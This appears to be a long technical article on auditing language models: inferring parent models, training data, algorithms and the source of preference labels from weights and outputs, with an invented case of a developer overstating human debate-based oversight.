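# Inferring how a language model was post-trained from its weights and behavior

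## What a finished model can show about its training

Post-training comes after pretraining and turns a language model from a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. During pretraining, a developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, until the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1, gives George W. Bush's name and dates in office and stops.

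Developers often release a model's finished weights with a report on how they trained it, and outsiders can seldom check the report except by examining the model itself. How much they can learn this way is unsettled. In *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, a lecture at the University of Southern California, Finlayson (2026) asked whether one can infer how a developer trained an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and answered on a slide, "An open question!"

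### The usual sequence

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first. The developer collects prompts with responses worth imitating and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each response token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is still next-token prediction, but on much less text, chosen more carefully. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples by Lambert's account, most of them written by people. SFT datasets have since grown, and models now write more of the responses. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and every intermediate checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2.27 million SFT examples for the 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, with most of the responses written by other language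 models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

Preference optimization trains a model on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. In the older version, the developer first trains a reward model to score responses as a judge would, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen reference copy of the model. Olmo 3 Think went through one pass of DPO over 200,000 pairs.

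Current reinforcement learning needs prompts and a way of scoring answers, but no example responses. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model write several responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. Suppose the model answers a math problem eight times and gets it right twice, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group's mean is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the right answers more probable. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect. The original algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, a step the Olmo developers dropped. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Think used about 105,000 prompts.

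Developers usually follow this order, but they sometimes depart from it. Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a last alignment stage, according to the checkpoints that *Represented but misread* (2026) lists. Olmo 3 also has "RL-Zero" variants, which received reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. DeepSeek R1 alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning, with two rounds of each. Some 2026 recipes train nine or more specialist models and then distill them into one, so a judgment may have shaped a specialist directly and the released model only through distillation. Companies with products in use rarely go through post-training just once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data, safety policies and reward models that developers keep updating. For an auditor, "the base model" is therefore the checkpoint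 from which the post-training under examination started, and that checkpoint may itself have a long training history.

### Where the judgments enter

An oversight method is the procedure that produces the judgments used in training, such as human ranking, AI feedback or debate. It affects the weights only through its output, which may be labels on pairs, scores on responses, or texts to imitate. A label that ranks response A above response B has the same effect on the weights whether a panel of experts discussed it for an hour or a script assigned it.

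Identifying the algorithm used to train a model does not necessarily identify the judge, as Olmo 3 shows. The developers built the Think model's 200,000 DPO pairs without a judge, by labelling a response from Qwen 3 32B, a strong model, as preferred over one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a far weaker one. DPO on these pairs improved the model, while further SFT on Qwen 3 32B's texts made it worse. Olmo 3 Instruct was also trained with DPO, but a GPT model judged some of its roughly 260,000 pairs, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes. In the reinforcement learning stage, programs check the mathematics, code and instruction-following, and Qwen 3 32B scores the open-ended chat from 0 to 1. Because Qwen 3 32B both wrote preferred responses and later acted as a judge, an auditor who found traces of Qwen in Olmo 3 Think could not tell from those traces alone which role had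 left them.

### An invented case

The following case is invented, and the numbers in it describe no real model. A developer announces a new assistant and says that human judges ranked 200,000 response pairs, each after watching two AI models debate which response was better, and that the assistant then learned from those rankings by DPO. Debate appeals as an oversight method because a judge who could not evaluate a hard answer unaided might manage it after hearing the best case on each side. It is also slow and expensive, which gives a developer a reason to cut corners. Three rival accounts fit the same announcement:

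- (a) A cheap reward model ranked every pair.
- (b) Debate ranked only 10% of the pairs, and something cheaper ranked the rest.
- (c) The debates took place and the developer has the logs, but the labels used in training carried no information from them. Perhaps the judges ranked the responses before the debates began.

Under each of these accounts, the developer reports oversight that had little or no influence on the weights. Account (c) is the difficult case because every document the developer hands over could be genuine.

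### Four questions

An auditor of a finished model may ask which model it descends from, which algorithm post-trained it, which data its developer used, and who or what supplied the judgments used in training. These questions get harder in roughly that order.

A model's ancestry is the easiest part of its training to infer, because fine-tuning leaves much of the model's behavior unchanged. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses only model outputs. It measures how often two models produce the same next token on random prompts and compares that rate with the rate for unrelated control models. Across more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the models it identified as descendants were real ones (precision), and it found 80–90% of all real descendants (recall).

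The algorithm is harder to identify from behavior, since SFT on good answers and reinforcement learning toward good answers can produce models that answer in much the same way. The weight change is the natural place to look. It is the later checkpoint's weights minus the earlier one's, written ΔW for a single weight matrix. Finlayson suggested one narrow test of this kind, based on Muon, a rule for turning gradients into weight updates. Muon evens out each update's singular values, which are the strengths of the separate directions in which a matrix acts, so unusually even singular values in a model would hint that its developer used Muon. The lecture listed the idea as not yet researched.

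Membership inference, which means determining whether a particular example was in the training data, mostly fails at realistic scale. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) post-trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on more than 2.5 million known examples, then tested twelve detection methods. The best had an average AUC of 0.529, where 0.5 is chance. Proportions may be easier to recover than single examples. *WARP* (2026) estimates each kind of data's share of the training mixture from weights alone. Its estimates were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2 Small, both tiny models by current standards.

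A finished model holds no record of who made the judgments used to train it, but an auditor may be able to tell whether they came from people or machines if the developer hands over the labels. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to make this distinction using only the scores and the texts being judged. It exploits the known biases of machine judges, such as a preference for long or complex answers. On graded pairwise preferences, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 63.9% from a single label and 85.0% from sixteen labels by the same judge. When the researchers reduced the scale to better or worse, which is all that DPO uses, F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7%. Mixing several machine judges also lowered performance, and stronger models were harder to tell from people. Even with a perfect detector, the auditor would still need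 evidence that the model was trained on these labels and no others.

In the invented case, the developer and all three rivals agree on the parent model, the use of DPO and the 200,000 pairs. They disagree only about the judgments. An auditor who settled the three easier questions would be no closer to knowing whether debate had any effect.

### What the auditor holds

| Artifact | What it permits | What it leaves open |
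|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Comparing answers with those of suspected parents; probing for habits and biases | Anything that depends on the weights |
| Final weights | Computing the probability of any text; inspecting internal activity | The weight change, for want of a starting point |
| Final weights and base model | Computing ΔW; comparing how probable each model finds the same response | Which stage caused which part of the change |
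| Intermediate checkpoints | Assigning changes to single stages | Where the labels in a stage came from |
| Candidate dataset from the developer | Testing whether its examples left a trace; examining its labels | Whether the developer used other data or other labels |

With the base model, an auditor can compute a log-ratio for any response, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the base model. Several later tests use this number. Without the base model, in Finlayson's words, "you have no reference to diff against". Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B without its base model, so outsiders cannot compute its ΔW. Checkpoints can also mislead an auditor who has only the files. According to the Olmo report, the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think is a weighted average of two runs with different learning rates, so its ΔW does not come from any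 single run.

Writers on auditing usually divide access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they disagree about what each includes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) counts training data and checkpoints as part of white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits white-box access to activations, weights and architecture, and puts training data and logs in a separate class, "outside-the-box". Naming the artifacts is therefore safer than relying on the labels. In practice, third parties mostly get black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access to make the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI more specific. It suggests that the lowest level, outputs and minimal information, might suit a minor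 update to an existing model. Another round of post-training could easily count as a minor update.

At the other extreme, a developer can make inference unnecessary. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model whose training run anyone can verify operation by operation, down to a single hash, a short fingerprint of the whole computation. A similar record of post-training would prove that a given file of labels went into the model, but not that a debate produced those labels, so it could not rule out rival (c).

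### Weighing the evidence

A test result supports a claim only to the extent that the result would be less likely if a rival claim were true. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result under one hypothesis by its probability under another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test flags 80% of false debate claims (its true positive rate) and 5% of honest ones (its false positive rate). A flag then multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 16, but the final odds also depend on how common false claims are. If an auditor tests 100 developers and ten of them are misreporting, the auditor should expect 8 correct flags and 4.5 wrong ones, so more than a third of the flagged developers would be honest. The choice of rival matters just as much. A test may show beyond doubt that the 200,000 pairs affected the assistant without supporting the developer's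 claim over its three rivals, because all three predict the same effect.

Most tests produce a score, and the auditor chooses the threshold above which to raise a flag. AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds and equals the chance that a random true case scores above a random false one. It can hide how reliable the highest-scoring flags are, which is what an auditor most needs to know. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, examined a simple attack on an image classifier. The attack takes a low loss (a small prediction error) as a sign that an image was in the training set. It was right 60% of the time on a balanced sample, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be training images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no training images. They recommend reporting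 the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the sensible measure when a flag amounts to an accusation.

To measure a false positive rate, an auditor needs cases where the model is known not to have trained on the disputed data, and for large models these are scarce. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, define the ideal comparison as the same model trained without that data. Outsiders cannot train that model because they do not know the rest of the training set and could not afford the run. A common substitute is to measure false positives on texts from after the model's training cutoff, but those differ from older texts in date and topic, and a test may detect only those differences. Zhang, Liu and Wei avoided this problem by setting aside 250 examples per task before training. They also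 trained classifiers to separate used from unused examples by their text alone, a check that deserves wider use. The best of these classifiers averaged 0.52 to 0.53 at each stage, so the top detection method, at 0.529, did no better than a classifier that ignored the model.

In the invented case, the auditor should compare the released assistant with models trained from the same checkpoint, with the same DPO run on the same pairs. One model would use labels from judges who watched debates, and the others would use the labels that each rival implies. The auditor then checks which model the released assistant most resembles. The differences may be small. If a reward model picks the same winner as the debate judges on 80% of pairs, rival (a) changes 40,000 labels. Rival (b), with the same reward model ranking the other nine tenths, changes 36,000. The two rivals therefore differ on only 4,000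 pairs, 2% of the data. Two runs on the real debate labels would also differ somewhat by chance, and the auditor would have to measure that variation first. Retraining a 7-billion-parameter model this way is feasible, since *WildTrace* ran all three stages on 32 GPUs. Probably only the developer could do it for a frontier model, because no one else has the starting checkpoint, the pairs and the computing power.

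## Finding the parent model and checking for copied outputs

An auditor needs the right parent model to compute a weight change or a log-ratio, and can't always find it from the developer's files. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3, as a base model plus a checkpoint from each stage of post-training. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the SFT checkpoint with the main version of the base model and found a cosine of 0.00 over all 112 weight matrices. The cosine treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and compares the directions of the two lists. It is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights so little that a child's cosine with its parent usually stays above 0.99. A cosine of 0.00 means the two models did not even start from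 the same random weights.

The real parent was in a side branch of the base model's repository. The developers ran the last phase of pretraining, known as mid-training, three times. The final checkpoint of the third run has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the SFT model, compared with 0.991 for the first two runs, which the developers describe as exploratory. The documentation does not explain why the main version is a different model, and Altaf had not confirmed the cause with the maintainers.

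An auditor who subtracted the wrong base could hardly have detected the mistake from the stable rank of the difference, which is low when a few strong directions dominate a matrix. Altaf found that stable rank, as a fraction of its maximum, was 0.077 for the difference from the wrong base, 0.080 for the real update and 0.336 for random noise. Any two trained matrices differ in a structured way, so the wrong difference looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update. Its size would have revealed the mistake, but stable rank ignores size. If two sets of weights are equally large overall, a cosine of 0.995 means that their difference is about a tenth of that size, while a cosine of 0.00 means that it is 1.4 times as large as either set.

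The invented debate case has a milder version of the same problem. If the developer releases only the pretrained model, ΔW also includes the changes from any SFT done before DPO, so the auditor cannot tell how much of ΔW came from the rankings.

### Ancestry tests on weights

Computing the cosine between two models' weights takes no prompts or data, but the models must have the same shape. Altaf found values of 0.99 or more for seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Three specialist models for mathematics and code, which their developer had trained on far more data, scored only 0.20 to 0.60 against their bases. Those values are still far above chance, since two independent random matrices with a million entries each have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero. Further training gradually lowers the cosine, so a cutoff of 0.99 would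 wrongly label the specialists as unrelated to their bases. Close relatives can also be hard to tell apart, as the real parent of the OLMo 2 SFT model scored only 0.004 higher than its exploratory siblings.

A developer who wants to hide a parent can also easily defeat the cosine comparison. Reordering the neurons inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but leaves every output the same. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use a "spectral fingerprint" that reordering does not affect. For each weight matrix, they take the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, which equals the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A model with 32 layers yields a list of 32 numbers for each type of matrix, such as the one that produces attention queries. They correlate each list with the matching list from the other model, stretching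 the shorter list if the models differ in depth. They then average the correlations over the types of matrix.

The measure is much better at detecting a common parent than a common developer. Pairs with a common base scored at least 0.997, and pairs from the same series but of different sizes, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, scored at most 0.930. A threshold anywhere in that gap would have separated all 30 pairs. Telling same-series pairs from unrelated ones was harder, with an AUC of 0.850. The shared-base signal survived quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), pruning, merging and further training on another model's outputs. It also survived tiny random noise added to every weight, although the same noise cut the score for Gemma 2B against Gemma 7B from 0.617 to 0.029.

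The score is close to 1 for every descendant of the same base, so it identifies the family but not the exact checkpoint. It is also less robust to deliberate changes than to accidental ones. In most current models, a developer can double one matrix in a feed-forward layer and halve another without changing any output. Rescaling the matrices this way, with a different factor in each layer, would disrupt the list of sizes on which the score depends.

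### Ancestry tests on outputs

The next-token test by Nikolić and colleagues works even on the many models that are available only through an interface that returns text. Most of its errors come from how it reaches a verdict. The auditor avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would complete the same way, and runs a z-test for each control model to check whether the suspect agrees more often with the candidate parent than with that control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suspect agrees with the candidate on 45% of prompts and with the closest control on 40%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time with 300 prompts, but only about once in 20,000 tries with 3,000 prompts.

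Because the auditor runs one test per control, the chance of at least one fluke grows with the number of controls. The Holm–Bonferroni correction compensates by setting stricter thresholds for the smallest p-values (a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance is at work). With ten controls and an overall limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must fall below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The auditor declares ancestry only if all ten tests pass.

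The 5% limit accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for unrelated models that really do behave alike. Adding prompts makes the test more likely to mistake such models for related ones, because it picks up smaller similarities. Among models with under a billion parameters, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. The choice of controls matters more than the number of prompts. With four randomly chosen controls, precision was 55% for general-purpose models and below 10% for the smaller models, a mixed group that included medical and coding specialists. Coding models behave alike whether or not they are related, so an auditor testing one needs other coding models among the controls.

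Some newer methods choose prompts on which unrelated models are unlikely to agree. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the candidate parent gets wrong, because competent models share right answers, while an unusual wrong answer is more likely to be inherited. It keeps a question only if the parent picks the same wrong option however the options are ordered and prefers it by a wide margin, and unrelated models rarely pick it. The score is the fraction of the suspect's answers that match the parent's. In one example with Qwen2.5 7B as the parent, its instruction-tuned descendant matched 39 of 40 selected answers and the unrelated Qwen3 1.7B matched 10. On 40 random questions, the counts were 32 and 21.

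This test reached an AUC of 0.967 across 770 pairs of models and caught 87.8% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, an auditor who screens 1,000 models, ten of them real descendants, should expect about nine correct flags and ten wrong ones. The method needs the parent's token probabilities, which a third party may lack. Like Nikolić and colleagues, its designers assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test.

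Shared training data is a harder confound to remove. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave models 250 short prompts, mostly about facts, and collected the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest near its last layer. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either. Three Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on identical data from separate random starting weights, averaged 0.48 with one another, while three fine-tuned models averaged 0.39 with their base models. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the averages were 0.35 and 0.33. Three pairs per group is a small sample, but the models with no common parent still scored at least as high as the parent-child pairs. The resemblance extended to models that other organizations had trained on the same corpus, including one with a different tokenizer and one that was not a transformer.

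Wu and colleagues also tried to recover the parents of five smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. The true base ranked among the top two of 33 candidates every time, but came first only once. In two cases the instruction-tuned version of the base ranked higher. Output similarity can narrow the search to a few related models, but the auditor then needs weights or a more precise test to find the parent.

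### Statistical guarantees

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that returns a set of likely ancestors instead of a single verdict. This suits models with several ancestors, such as a fine-tune of a fine-tune. The procedure measures how far each candidate's answers lie from the target's, then tests whether the closest candidate is closer than one would expect if all candidates were equally distant. It estimates this by shuffling the distances among the candidates, within each prompt, a thousand times. If the closest candidate passes the test, it joins the ancestor set and the test repeats on the rest, until a candidate fails.

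As the number of prompts grows, the set includes every true ancestor with a probability of at least 95%, or whatever level the auditor chooses. On a benchmark of 455 models, with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. The guarantee doesn't limit how many non-ancestors enter the set. For targets with a single parent, the results got worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain similar models from the parent's family.

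The same calculation can help check a developer's claim not to have copied another model. It gives a p-value for the whole pool of candidates, which averaged above 0.85 when the pool contained no ancestor and close to zero when it contained one. A high p-value means that no candidate stood out. It doesn't rule out descent from a model outside the pool, and it may reflect a weak test.

A guarantee that holds even between models with the same training data must rest on something unique to one training run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order in which the model saw its data. When a model trains on a passage, the passage becomes much more probable under the model, and later training reverses part of that increase. Potts, a co-author of that paper, shows this in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (2026)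 for a single passage inserted into the training of OLMo 2 7B. The loss on the passage fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175. At the end of a run, passages seen late in training therefore tend to be slightly more probable than passages seen early.

The test takes these steps:

1. The auditor obtains a random sample of the parent's training examples, with the position of each in the training order.
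2. For each example, the auditor computes its log-probability under the suspect and subtracts its log-probability under an unrelated reference model, which removes most of the variation due to some texts being easier to predict.
3. The auditor computes the rank correlation between these differences and the positions.
4. A standard formula converts the correlation into a p-value.

The p-value is reliable because developers normally shuffle their data. If the suspect is independent of the parent's training run, its probabilities can correlate with the random order only by chance, whatever the data contain. Two models trained on the same corpus in different orders are similar in many ways, but each one's probabilities correlate only with its own training order. Potts notes that the original Pythia study found no link between a text's position in training and its memorization, and attributes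 this to the study's strict criterion, which counted only verbatim recall.

The correlations are only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many tokens. The main experiments used 100,000 for Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo models. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned descendants with 1 to 12 billion parameters and obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The test nearly missed three small models, but fine-tuning had badly damaged them, raising their loss on ordinary text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. The test also found an error in public records. A widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters is publicly documented as trained on a de-duplicated corpus, but it correlates with the order of the original corpus, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

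This method requires someone to disclose the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could release part of it, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. They tested pretraining data, but the same reasoning applies to any stage in which the developer shuffled the examples. In the invented case, a log of the order of the 200,000 pairs might help link the released assistant to that DPO run, but it would not show who ranked the pairs.

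### Differences that chance alone produces

Models trained on the same data with the same settings can still produce distinguishable outputs if their random seeds differ. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, then trained a classifier to identify which model had generated a text. When three models differed only in random seed, which set both the starting weights and the order of the data, the classifier was right 46.1% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. When only the starting weights differed, its accuracy was 39.9%. When the models differed in learning rate, it was 49.4%.

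These figures are for single passages, and combining many passages improves accuracy. Given 200 passages from one model, a classifier that is right 46% of the time would pick the right model about 92 times and, if its errors were evenly split, each of the others about 54 times. An auditor with plenty of text could therefore tell the three models apart almost every time by choosing the model picked most often.

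Models can differ before training begins. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random sequences to untrained transformers and found that some predicted one favorite token far more often than chance. A 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-2 model initialized from one seed predicted the same token for 6.35% of sequences, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. A second seed produced a different favorite, predicted for 10.20% of sequences. The bias was much weaker, at under 0.1%, in a small model with the LLaMA-2 architecture. The researchers report that these preferences persist through training, and they use them to tell apart models that differ only in their starting weights.

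This makes it risky to claim that a fingerprint identifies a training method. A classifier that separates a model trained on debate rankings from one trained on a reward model's rankings may be detecting only the chance differences that any two runs would show. The auditor needs several runs per method, each with its own seed, and must test the classifier on runs it has never seen, not just on new passages from the same runs.

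The number of runs also limits the strength of the evidence. Even a result in which every debate run scores above every reward-model run would occur by chance one time in 20 with three runs per method, and one time in 252 with five. Variation between runs may be a smaller problem for post-training than for the models that Suzuki and colleagues trained from scratch, because runs from a common checkpoint start with identical weights, though data order and random sampling would still vary.

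### Copied outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", so the student can take on much of the teacher's behavior without inheriting any of its weights. Ancestry tests on the weights would correctly show that the two are unrelated, so detecting distillation takes other evidence.

The teacher's owner can prepare to detect copying by marking the teacher's outputs. At each step of generation, a secret key and the last few tokens select a pseudo-random part of the vocabulary, the green list, and the owner makes the teacher favor tokens on it. A student that trains on enough of this text learns a weaker version of the same preference. To test a suspected student, the owner feeds it *n* contexts and measures *g*, the average probability it gives to green tokens. If green tokens make up a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary, a model that has never seen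 the marked text should average about *γ*. If *g* is higher, a conservative p-value is exp(−2*n*(*g* − *γ*)²). For example, if *γ* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.52, the p-value is 0.45 with 1,000 contexts, which is not evidence of copying, and 0.0003 with 10,000.

Favoring green tokens makes the teacher's answers worse, so the owner wants the strongest mark for the least damage. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) accounts for how a student learns by running a stand-in for the student, called a proxy, alongside the teacher. The simple method raises every green token's score by the same amount. This method instead changes each token's score in proportion to *q*(1 − *L*) if the token is green and −*qL* if it is not, where *q* is the proxy's probability for that token and *L* is its total probability for green tokens. This mainly favors green tokens that a student would plausibly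 produce anyway, because training on them does most to raise its overall preference for green tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the typical p-value was 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the simple method at the same teacher accuracy. The method worked without knowledge of the student's architecture. A p-value of 0.01 would still be weak evidence for a public accusation, and only someone with the key can run the test.

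Outsiders usually have to work without planted marks. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the auditor has the student's weights and can query several possible teachers. The method generates synthetic inputs on which the student is confident, runs them through the student and each teacher, and picks the teacher whose outputs match best. This raised accuracy over the strongest alternative by 59.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and by 20.0% for text-to-image models. The study did not cover language models, so its accuracy figures don't apply to them. The method can also identify the true teacher only if it is among the candidates.

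Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a teacher leaves a general resemblance in language models distilled from it, and that this resemblance can confuse an ancestry test. The closest match for the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation was another R1 distillation with a different base, ahead of the model's own parent. The two shared a teacher, but they also came from related Qwen bases, so the resemblance cannot be attributed to the teacher alone.

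### Distillation and claims of human supervision

Evidence of distillation would refute a claim that people wrote all the training responses, but the developer in the invented case claims only that people ranked them. Models write the responses in many preference datasets, and people can rank those as easily as human-written ones. But if the assistant first learned from a teacher's answers, much of its good behavior could come from the teacher, and so from whoever or whatever judged the teacher's answers during the teacher's post-training. The human rankings could then be real but have contributed little.

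An auditor would also need to find out when the copying happened. A low p-value on the green-list test shows that the student's outputs depend on the teacher's key, but the marked text could have come from web pages in the pretraining data. The auditor could run the test on both the base model and the assistant. If only the assistant produces more green tokens than chance would predict, the marked text probably came from the post-training data.

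A clean result is even weaker evidence, because these tests look for a teacher's text and a machine judge need not supply any. Under rival (a), the reward model contributes only one bit per pair, its choice of winner. Somebody else may have written both responses, and the reward model may be unable to write at all. The assistant could therefore pass every distillation test in this section even if a machine made all 200,000 judgments.

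## Telling training algorithms apart from the weight change

Models trained by different algorithms can perform almost identically. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on arithmetic puzzles. GRPO raised its accuracy from 20.5% to 74.5%, and evolution strategies raised it to 75.1%. Evolution strategies try many random changes to all the weights and move toward the ones that score best, without computing gradients. An auditor could not tell the two algorithms apart from these scores, but evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had.

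Evolution strategies are still unusual in post-training. An auditor will more often want to know whether a model was trained with SFT, DPO or GRPO, which leave weaker traces in the weight change, ΔW. Looking for these traces also requires the right starting checkpoint, which was surprisingly hard to find for the OLMo 2 release.

### Four measurements

Most studies describe a weight change with some or all of these numbers:

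- The norm, ‖ΔW‖_F, is the size of the change. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW.
- The share of unchanged entries is the fraction of ΔW that is zero, or closer to zero than some tolerance.
- The stable rank, ‖ΔW‖²_F/‖ΔW‖²₂, measures how many directions carry the change. ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value, σ₁, and ‖ΔW‖²_F equals the sum of all the squared singular values, so the stable rank is (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁². It is 1 if a single direction carries everything.
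- The cosine, which also serves to compare whole models, here compares two updates, ΔW and ΔW′. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by ‖ΔW‖_F × ‖ΔW′‖_F.

Three invented updates to a 2 × 2 matrix show how these numbers can disagree.

| Update | ΔW, row by row | Norm | Unchanged entries | Stable rank | Cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.03, 0), (0, 0.04) | 0.05 | 50% | 1.56 | 1 |
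| B | (0.04, 0), (0, −0.03) | 0.05 | 50% | 1.56 | 0 |
| C | (0.025, 0.025), (0.025, 0.025) | 0.05 | 0% | 1 | 0.7 |

The singular values of A are 0.04 and 0.03, so its stable rank is (0.0016 + 0.0009)/0.0016, or 1.56. A and B differ only in direction, and their directions don't overlap at all. C changes every entry, but in a single pattern, so its stable rank is 1, the lowest possible.

The stable rank of a full-sized matrix is hard to interpret without knowing the value for random noise. For a noise matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, it is about *mn*/(√*m* + √*n*)², which is 250 for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and 444 for a 1,000 × 4,000 one. Altaf divides the stable rank by the largest possible rank, which is 1,000 for both of these matrices, and reports every value next to its noise baseline.

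The choice of measure matters as much as the baseline. Altaf ran SFT on Qwen2.5 0.5B and found that 97% of the update's singular values were at least 1% as large as the biggest one, compared with 99.6% for noise, so the update looked almost random by that count. But its stable rank was 0.097 of the maximum, compared with 0.436 for noise. The two measures differ because the update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and the count gives every direction above the 1% threshold the same weight.

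### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning changes only 5–30% of a model's parameters and leaves the rest effectively unchanged, which looked like a simple way to recognize it. Nearly every matrix had some changes, and runs with different seeds, data and algorithms tended to change the same weights more often than chance would predict. The updates were also "nearly full-rank", which is compatible with a low stable rank for the reason just given.

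*The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted unchanged weights using a stricter definition that allows for the rounding of stored weights. By that definition, SFT left 0.6–18.8% of weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 36–92%. The lowest reinforcement learning figure, 36.3%, came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of tasks, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on mathematics had 68.3% of its weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always leave 70% or more of weights unchanged, but any cutoff between 19% and 36% would have sorted these models correctly.

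Much of the contrast comes from the way developers store weights. The usual format, bf16, keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so rounding erases changes smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02, for example, must move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. Common optimizers move a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and *AuroraRL* (2026) puts typical learning rates at about 0.000001 for post-training and 0.0001 for pretraining. This weight's stored value would therefore change after about 80 steps in the same direction at the post-training rate, but after one step at the pretraining rate.

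*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) shows that rounding can hide almost all of the weight changes from a single update. In a GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the trainer kept its master copy of the weights in a 32-bit format. An update changed all but 0.54% of those weights, but only 0.61% differed after conversion to bf16. Small changes still add up in the master copy, so a whole run changes far more of the bf16 weights than a single update does.

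*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main factor in how many weights appear unchanged. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm seems to matter little. In the *AuroraRL* measurements on Qwen3 8B, GRPO, RLOO and OPO each changed about 1% of the stored weights per step.

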